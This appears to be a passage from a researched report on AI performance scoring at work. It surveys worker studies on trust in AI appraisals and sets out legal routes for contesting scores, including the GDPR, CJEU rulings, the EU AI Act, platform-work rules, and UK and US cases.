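The workers in these experiments were mostly being coached, or paid a few dollars for an hour's work. Researchers have had to rely on surveys and interviews to study scores that affect wages. Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 British call centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. Most of the workers had their voices recorded constantly, and such recordings typically feed software that analyses the sentiment in a call.

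The representatives said the software caused considerable stress. They said sentiment scores can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%, or £80 for a handler with a possible monthly bonus of £200. Some workers had seen their scores drop without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and software suppliers usually say that the systems analyse only the technical content of a call, but many representatives doubted this. They suspected that the software reacts to tone and accent and may put neurodivergent workers at a disadvantage.

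The unexplained drops could have several causes. The software may mishear some people, as the representatives fear. Or it may be scoring accurately where supervisors were generous, in which case nearly everyone's score should fall. A general fall would not change the ranking, but people could still lose their bonuses. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whose scores fell and replaying a sample of the calls.

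The interviews are credible evidence of how workers feel, but they can't establish whether the scores are wrong. Union representatives hear most from members who have a problem, and workers who are angry about their scores may be more likely to fill in a survey. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Representatives also objected that employers often consulted them only after deciding to adopt the software, which would be a grievance even if every score were right.

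### Satisfaction with AI appraisals

For *The Role of AI in Performance Appraisal* (2025), Pan, Froese and Xue first asked 1,002 full-time employees of large American companies to read a description of an appraisal and say how satisfied they would be with it. People were less satisfied when the AI had more power over the decision and when it was hard to understand. They were more satisfied when employees had a say in the procedure, and slightly more satisfied when the AI seemed humanlike.

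The researchers then surveyed 321 American workers who had experienced AI appraisals, and reported the same pattern. The strongest finding is about complexity, as workers who found the AI hard to understand were clearly less satisfied. The finding about power is much weaker. Workers whose AI had more power were, if anything, slightly more satisfied, and the relationship turned slightly negative only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the system's complexity and how much say the worker had.

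The sample has a more serious limit, because about nine in ten of these workers agreed that their AI appraisal had been rather positive compared with their peers' or their own usual results. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about workers whom an AI scored badly, who are the most likely to have a complaint.

Pan and colleagues recommend that human supervisors keep the final decision. This may well make employees more comfortable, but it wouldn't necessarily make their ratings more accurate, since managers who overrule low scores often do so to protect a relationship.

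### Who prefers an AI evaluator

Not all workers prefer to have a person judge them. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH research finds employees perceive computers as more trustworthy* (2025) describes an experiment by Yunshil Cha, who asked 120 people to imagine working for a supervisor who had already recommended either them or their teammates for promotion. Participants then rated how much they would trust an evaluation, from 1 to 7.

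| Supervisor had recommended | Trust in an AI evaluation | Trust in the supervisor's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's teammates | 4.66 | 2.71 |
| The participant | 4.43 | 5.08 |

Trust in the AI barely changed. Nearly all the difference came from trust in the supervisor, so the experiment is better evidence of how people feel about a biased supervisor than of how much they trust software.

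Expected bias may also affect how hard people work. Indiana University's Kelley School of Business summarises two experiments by Ashley Sauciuc, Jason Brown and Joseph Burke, in which people from underrepresented minorities worked harder when an AI would evaluate them than when a manager would. For white men, the summary reports the opposite pattern in its text but quotes Brown as describing "little difference". Burke stressed that the experiments concerned the bias people expect, not the bias a real system might have.

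Some workers worry that AI will ignore their circumstances. In *Employee Preferences for Artificial Intelligence-driven Performance Evaluation Systems*, Bol, Brown and LaViers (2023) had people play a salesperson at a robotics company and vote on who should evaluate them, from 1 (strongly prefer a human) to 5 (strongly prefer AI). The AI and the manager would have the same performance data. Support for AI averaged 2.93 when business was stable and 2.43 when the pandemic had disrupted the company. Participants in the disrupted company worried more that the AI would not fairly consider their situation, but their worries about a human manager did not change significantly.

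In effect, these participants believed that systems overlook circumstances, which is the second premise of the argument that AI entrenches attribution errors. Their fear is reasonable when an employer does not say what its system takes into account. Their confidence in human managers is harder to justify, because admissions staff gave too much credit for grades raised by lenient marking even when they saw each college's average grade.

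A second experiment by Bol and colleagues suggests that self-interest partly explains which evaluator people prefer. People with strong social skills preferred a human evaluator, and considered one fairer, when they shared an office with their manager. When they worked from home, social skills made no significant difference to this preference. In both experiments, people who had experienced discrimination at work leaned more towards AI. Like Cha's participants, they favoured the evaluator whose mistakes were less likely to hurt them.

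All these people were reacting to a hypothetical job, and few had much at stake. Their answers are useful for understanding what workers worry about, but not for predicting how many will quit or slow down.

### Why perceived fairness and accuracy can diverge

Workers' sense of fairness is not a reliable test of a scoring system, because they usually don't know their own true performance and so can't tell whether a score is accurate. They tend to compare the score with their opinion of themselves, and people blame the situation for their failures more readily than they credit it for their successes.

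Workers also compare themselves with the colleagues they know. Suppose working on a bank's complaints line lowers a handler's rating by 12 points and the bank doesn't adjust for this. The ranking within the complaints team still looks right to its handlers because they have all lost the same 12 points. They may never find out that, with those points restored, the best of them would outrank most of the enquiries team. If the bank adds the points back, its scores become more accurate, but the enquiries handlers who drop down the ranking may well feel cheated.

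Bol and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Newman, Fast and Harmon in which people considered an AI's evaluation less fair than a manager's, even when the two were identical. Similarly, the debt collectors who believed their feedback came from AI trusted it less, whether or not it actually did.

Distrust of AI managers can also disappear even when they pay less than human managers do. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* reports an experiment in which human and AI managers graded 382 players of the video game Minecraft. An AI manager that followed fixed rules paid 40% less than the human managers, yet its workers rated their treatment as equally fair and stayed as motivated. Workers with a human manager felt unfairly treated when their grade fell below their own estimate of their skill, but workers with this AI manager minded the gap much less.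 The researchers' explanation is that people see less intention behind a machine's decision and so are less likely to take a low grade as disrespect.

The same AI gave the grade "intermediate" 88% of the time, so it hardly distinguished between good and bad players. Workers accepted this harsh and uninformative system, but a second AI manager that paid 60% less lowered both perceived fairness and motivation. The sessions lasted about 40 minutes and the workers couldn't talk to one another, whereas colleagues in a real company would eventually compare their pay.

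An employer should be careful about treating a lack of complaints as approval. Co-op Legal Services says it has received no formal complaints about its call scoring, but this could mean either that the scores are accurate or that nobody has noticed they are wrong. Accurate scores may not win employees' approval either. Jebaratnam's *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* summarises a review of nine studies in which more consistent and accurate systems did not automatically seem fairer to employees, who also wanted to understand the reasoning, question it and have a say in how the employer used the system.

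None of these studies measured attribution errors in a deployed commercial system against a benchmark. The closest figure is the debt-collection software's error rate of under 1%, but that measures how accurately it identified mistakes in calls, not whether it lowered employees' scores because their debtors were difficult. A company that already assigns calls at random could create a benchmark fairly cheaply by giving some agents harder calls for a few weeks, checking whether the system marks them down, and asking them whether they thought their scores were fair.

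## How workers can contest a score

An employer that never tests its scoring system relies on workers to notice when a score is wrong. Contestability is a worker's practical ability to learn of a score, dispute it and have it changed. It matters to the fifth premise of the argument that AI entrenches attribution errors, because that premise covers appeals as well as audits. To contest a score, a worker has to know that it exists, see its inputs, get the reasons for it, reach a person with the power to change it, and obtain a remedy. A worker who gets stuck at any step usually keeps the score.

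### Following one score through the steps

Suppose a bank flags any call handler whose average customer rating stays below 3.5 stars for three months in a row, and flagged handlers lose their quarterly bonus. One handler on the complaints line averages 2.8 over the three months, while handlers across the bank average 4.1.

| Step | What the handler needs | What she can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
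| Knowing the score exists | Notice that the bank turns ratings into a flag | Why her bonus disappeared |
| Seeing the inputs | Her ratings, their number, and every other field the system used | The system doesn't use her phone line |
| Getting reasons | The rule, and what would have changed the outcome | The bank counts three low months in a row, whatever their cause |
| Reaching a person | Someone who can look up colleagues' ratings and overrule the flag | Handlers on her line average 2.9 |
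| Obtaining a remedy | A corrected score and the lost bonus | Whether the bank will also correct her colleagues' scores |

The inputs reveal the missing circumstance, but measuring its effect requires her colleagues' ratings, which aren't in her own file. The complaints line accounts for 1.2 of the 1.3 stars that separate her from the bank's average. If she receives 16 ratings a month and single ratings vary by about one star, chance typically moves her three-month average by 1 ÷ √48, or about 0.14 stars. That is enough to explain the remaining 0.1.

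The reasons show that the bank wrongly treats a streak of three low months as three separate pieces of evidence about her, when the same phone line produced all of them. Its rule will flag nearly everyone who works on that line.

Some errors wouldn't show up in the records. If the phones failed for a week and nobody logged it, the worker has to supply the date herself.

### Access to data and Article 22

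In the EU, workers can start with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers employers as well as internet companies. It gives them a right to a copy of their data, as does the British law behind the Uber drivers' audit, and the employer normally has a month to reply. This right applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Workers can also have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. The handler's ratings are accurate, so her best request is probably to have the phone line added to them.

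Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal is significant enough to qualify, and losing a large bonus probably is too, but a tip from coaching software probably isn't. The employer may still automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the worker explicitly consents. If the employer relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the worker get a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision.

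Lawyers have long worried about the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, as the barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. An employer could have a manager click "approve" under every score and say that a human decided.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder for a company that produces scores to avoid responsibility by saying that someone else makes the decisions. Its 2023 ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If it weren't, the court reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score, because the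 agency would say that it had decided nothing and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The same gap can exist between an employer and the vendor of its scoring software. The GDPR's definition of profiling also includes evaluating performance at work. But SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to an employer that scores its own staff.

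Whether a worker can rely on Article 22 also depends heavily on how often managers follow the scores. In the UNSW experiment with customer relationship scores, only about 42% of managers used a low score. An employer whose managers did the same could argue that they don't draw strongly on the software. That argument becomes much weaker if the employer's records show that managers approve 98% of low scores. The worker therefore needs figures that only the employer has.

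In SCHUFA, the CJEU said that national laws authorising automated decisions must require appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise the risk of errors. This passage is less famous than others in the judgment, but it may be the most useful to a worker contesting an attribution error. A scoring rule that ignores which phone line a worker is on seems to fit poorly with that standard. However, the court was discussing credit scoring, and a judge may not read the passage as a duty to adjust for territories and shifts.

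### The right to an explanation

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled a years-long dispute among lawyers by ruling that the GDPR requires an explanation of the particular decision, not only a general description of the system. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The court found that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and why it produced its result.

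To meet this duty, the company has to explain the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation wouldn't meet it, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have led to a different result.

That kind of explanation would suit the call handler well. The bank could tell her that an average of 3.5 in any one of the three months would have prevented the flag, and that a different phone line would not have. The second fact would show her the attribution error, which is that the system ignores which line she works on. She would have to ask about the phone line, though, since a bank that never considered it is unlikely to mention it.

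The right to an explanation applies to decisions that fall under Article 22, so a worker whose manager really does make the decision may get her data without the logic behind the score. The right can also take years to enforce, longer than a call handler's bonus would probably justify. An Austrian court ruled in the customer's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to get that ruling carried out when the CJEU answered in February 2025.

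### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

The best-known cases about work came before both rulings. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several claims by drivers, most of them in Britain, for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. A lower court had accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff made these decisions, but the appeal court found the human involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the employees reviewing the cases knew or were qualified to judge, and the drivers had no chance to speak to them.

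This reasoning applies to the fourth step, reaching a person who can change the score. A reviewer who sees the same signals as the software and never hears from the driver will tend to repeat the software's mistake. For example, a strange route looks like fraud until the driver explains that the police had closed a road.

The court also ordered Ola to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, which are similar to performance scores. In October 2023, after the drivers had won, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not properly explaining its decisions. The two rulings established that Uber had to let the drivers find out why it had accused them, but not that the drivers were innocent of fraud.

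### The AI Act's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act covers software that advises a human decision-maker, a case that Article 22 of the GDPR handles badly. It treats AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to monitor and evaluate workers, decide on promotion or dismissal, or allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission published draft guidelines on these high-risk uses in May 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that, under the draft, a system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their work performance, cannot use the Act's exemption for minor tools.

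*Article 26*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lists what an employer must do. Before using such a system, the employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A worker could use that last duty to argue that ratings without information about the phone line are inadequate, though the text does not specifically mention circumstances.

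Employers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If a score from January affects an annual review in December, the employer may have lawfully deleted the log by then, unless another law requires keeping it longer.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that vendors may also keep selling units of an existing model under the old conditions. A bank that installs call-scoring software in 2026 and doesn't change its design might never have to meet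 the new duties. Software built on a language model tends to change more often, so its vendor may find it harder to stay exempt.

A separate right to an explanation has a different start date. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask the employer to explain the main elements of a decision that seriously harms them and the role a high-risk system played in it, even if the decision was not fully automated. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the Act's timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the general start date for everything the Omnibus did not postpone. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a worker can use the right before then.

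The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only to people who can't get an explanation under the GDPR. Many workers may be in this group, because so many employers have a manager sign off the score.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's voice. It therefore probably covers software that infers a call handler's mood from her tone, but not software that searches the transcript for polite phrases.

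### Platform work

Riders and drivers who find work through apps have the most detailed rights on paper. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a platform to tell workers which automated systems it uses and the main parameters behind their decisions. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, pay compensation.

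These rules cover all five steps. The two-week deadline is the most valuable part for someone who can't earn during the dispute. The rules would have suited the Deliveroo riders in Bologna, whose booking scores did not reflect why they missed a shift.

All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). A directive binds governments, so workers in the other 23 countries generally can't enforce it against a private platform until their parliaments act. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

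Most workers with a performance score don't work through a platform, so the Platform Work Directive doesn't cover them. A pizza chain's employed driver may have a trip score much like a courier's but lack the courier's rights. Governments could extend those rights to employees like her, and the AI Act expressly allows national rules that are more favourable to workers. As of May 2026, Germany had no plans to extend them, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

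### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an employer can generally make significant decisions automatically unless it relies on sensitive data such as health records. It must still tell the worker about the decision and allow her to make her case, get a human to intervene and contest the result. These rules apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision, so British workers face much the same difficulty as workers relying on Article 22.

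An employee who loses a job over a bad score can also claim unfair dismissal, and a tribunal will ask whether the employer investigated properly and acted reasonably. Most such claims have required two years' service, and from January 2027 they will require six months. This is a strong remedy for dismissal, but it does little for a worker who keeps the job and loses a bonus every quarter because of low scores.

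Internal review therefore matters a great deal. In the British call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied, some handlers could ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while others found it hard to get a review. Many managers had a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked, so a handler may reach a manager who has the authority to change the score but doesn't know what to look for.

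### American states

American workers have no general federal right to see or contest a performance score, and most private employers can dismiss them for a poor one without showing that it is accurate. The exceptions are mainly state laws.

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal, and it forbids uses that result in discrimination. This notice lets workers know there may be a score to contest. An older Illinois law also lets employees inspect their personnel records and attach a statement if they disagree with something in them. A complaints handler could use the statement to compare her average with that of the whole complaints line, which might help her with the next manager who reads the file, even if the score stays.

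In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. The state's privacy regulator has written more limited rules. From January 2027, larger businesses that use technology in place of human judgment for decisions on pay, promotion or dismissal will have to notify workers and explain the logic on request. Workers can opt out in some cases, but an employer may instead offer an appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. Like Article 22, the rules don't apply if a human is genuinely involved from the start.

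Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone furthest, letting people correct wrong data and appeal harmful automated decisions, including decisions about their jobs. Before the law took effect, legislators postponed it and then replaced it with a narrower one.

### Teachers who took scores to court

Public employees in the United States have stronger rights, because the government may not take away a legally protected job without due process. Two groups of teachers have used this right to challenge value-added scores, with different arguments.

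The Houston school district used scores from a private company's software to decide which teachers to dismiss. The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge allowed its due process claim to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The company treated its software as a trade secret, and even the teachers' own expert, who had some access to it, could not reproduce the scores. The judge did not find that the scores were wrong, and he rejected the union's other main argument, that they were too poor a measure of teaching to be a rational basis for decisions.

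In the Houston case, the district had also told teachers that it could not fix one score alone. It would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and could change everyone else's results. A teacher who proved a data error might therefore still have kept the wrong score. The district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that the teachers could not independently verify.

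Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher in Great Neck, New York, challenged the score itself. The state gave her 14 points out of 20 for her pupils' growth in 2012–13 and 1 out of 20 the year after, though her pupils did far better than average on the state tests in both years. She sued the state's education commissioner, and in May 2016, in *Lederman v. King*, a New York judge struck down the second score as arbitrary and capricious.

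Most of the judge's several reasons describe attribution errors. The model seemed biased against teachers whose pupils had very high or very low results. High-scoring pupils had little room to show growth on the test. Small class sizes had too much effect on scores, and nobody could explain why the score fell from 14 to 1 when the two classes were so similar. He also objected that the state fixed in advance what share of teachers would fall into each category, so a teacher's rating did not depend only on how her own pupils did.

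Lederman's two consecutive scores made the mistake obvious, several academic experts supported her, and her husband, a lawyer, argued the case. A teacher whose score was consistently two points too low would have had much less evidence to show a judge. The ruling covered only Lederman's own score for one year, partly because New York had already suspended the use of such scores, so it did not help other teachers whose scores were wrong in the same way.

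Both cases depended on duties that apply to government employers, so employees of a private company can't bring the same claims, even if their employer uses the same software.

### What appeals achieve

Statistics on appeals come mostly from gig work, where platforms close accounts for low ratings, complaints and suspected fraud. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 workers in Texas for *The Gig Trap* (2025), a report on platform work in the United States. Nearly half of those who had lost access to an account said the platform later cleared them. This suggests that many closures are mistakes, but the figure comes from a few dozen people who reported their own cases, and people who feel wronged may be more willing to answer the survey.

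Even complete records would leave the error rate uncertain. Suppose a platform closes 1,000 accounts, 200 workers appeal, and the platform restores 100 of their accounts. Half of the appeals succeeded, but the number of mistaken closures depends on what we assume about the 800 workers who did not appeal.

| Assumption | Mistaken closures out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Half the restored workers were let off out of leniency, and nobody else had a good case | 50 |
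| Every restored worker was wrongly closed out, and nobody else was | 100 |
| Every restored worker was wrongly closed out, and so were half of the 800 who did not appeal | 500 |

Workers who know they broke a rule are less likely to appeal, which suggests a lower figure. But some workers give up because they don't understand the process, can't write a persuasive complaint in English or have already found other work, which suggests a higher one. The reviewers also make mistakes in both directions.

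The platform could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of the 800 closures that nobody appealed. If it checked 50 and found five mistakes, its best estimate would be 80 mistakes among the 800 and 180 in total. The estimate would be more trustworthy if the reviewer didn't know which cases had been appealed.

These figures are also of little use for measuring attribution errors. Confusing two drivers with similar names is a mistake about identity, but an attribution error can occur even when every rating is recorded correctly. For example, a platform may close a driver's account because of low ratings without considering that a restaurant was always late with the food. An appeal that checks only whether the ratings are real will uphold that decision.

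Under Seattle's rules for app-based workers, which took effect in January 2025, companies must usually give 14 days' notice before closing an account, hand over the records behind the decision, and have a person review any challenge. They may not close an account solely because of a figure based on aggregate customer ratings. The city's Office of Labor Standards enforces the rules but isn't due to start judging whether individual closures were justified until June 2027, so it is too early to know how often workers win.

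Appeals also correct errors in only one direction. A salesperson with a rich territory has no reason to complain that her score is too high. If a company corrects only the scores that workers dispute, scores inflated by good luck will stay too high. Appeals still help the workers whom the system underrated, but the company can't treat the undisputed scores as accurate.

### Trade secrets, cost and gaming

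Employers and vendors have three main objections to giving workers these rights. The first is trade secrecy. SCHUFA relied on it when it gave the woman her score and a broad outline of its method but would not reveal how it weighted each factor. Vendors have something to protect, since a competitor could copy a formula that took years to develop.

Courts have found ways around trade secret claims. Under the CJEU's Austrian ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake. The Houston judge thought the vendor could keep its secret, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores for dismissals. In most disputes about circumstances, the secret hardly matters,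 because the handler needs to know whether the system takes her phone line into account, not the exact weight it gives to a two-star rating.

The second objection is that appeals cost too much. If a call centre has 400 handlers, a tenth of them appeal each quarter, and each review takes 45 minutes, the reviews take 30 hours a quarter, which is modest next to the time managers save by not listening to calls. Appeals about the same outage or phone line would need only one investigation. Costs rise steeply if every correction changes everyone's score, as in Houston, but an employer can collect corrections during a fixed appeal period and recalculate once at the end.

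Appeals are harder to handle when an employer has a fixed quota of top ratings, because each successful appeal can lower somebody else's rating. That person then needs a chance to respond too. The employer could avoid this by adding a place to the quota for each successful appeal.

The last objection, that workers will game whatever they understand, is the most serious. A call handler who learns that the software counts the words "thank you" can repeat them to raise the score. But secrecy only partly prevents this, since workers trade guesses about how a system works, and some of the Amazon drivers covered their cameras without seeing a formula. Secrecy also penalises newcomers, who haven't heard the guesses yet.

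When explaining scores, employers can separate the factors that are easy to game from those that aren't. If a bank adjusts for the phone line a worker is on, telling her so doesn't help her game the score unless she can choose her line. If workers can choose, the bank has to watch for people who pick the complaints line just for the adjustment, though it may welcome volunteers for that line. When an explanation reveals a way to raise scores without improving the work, the employer also learns that the score was measuring the wrong thing.
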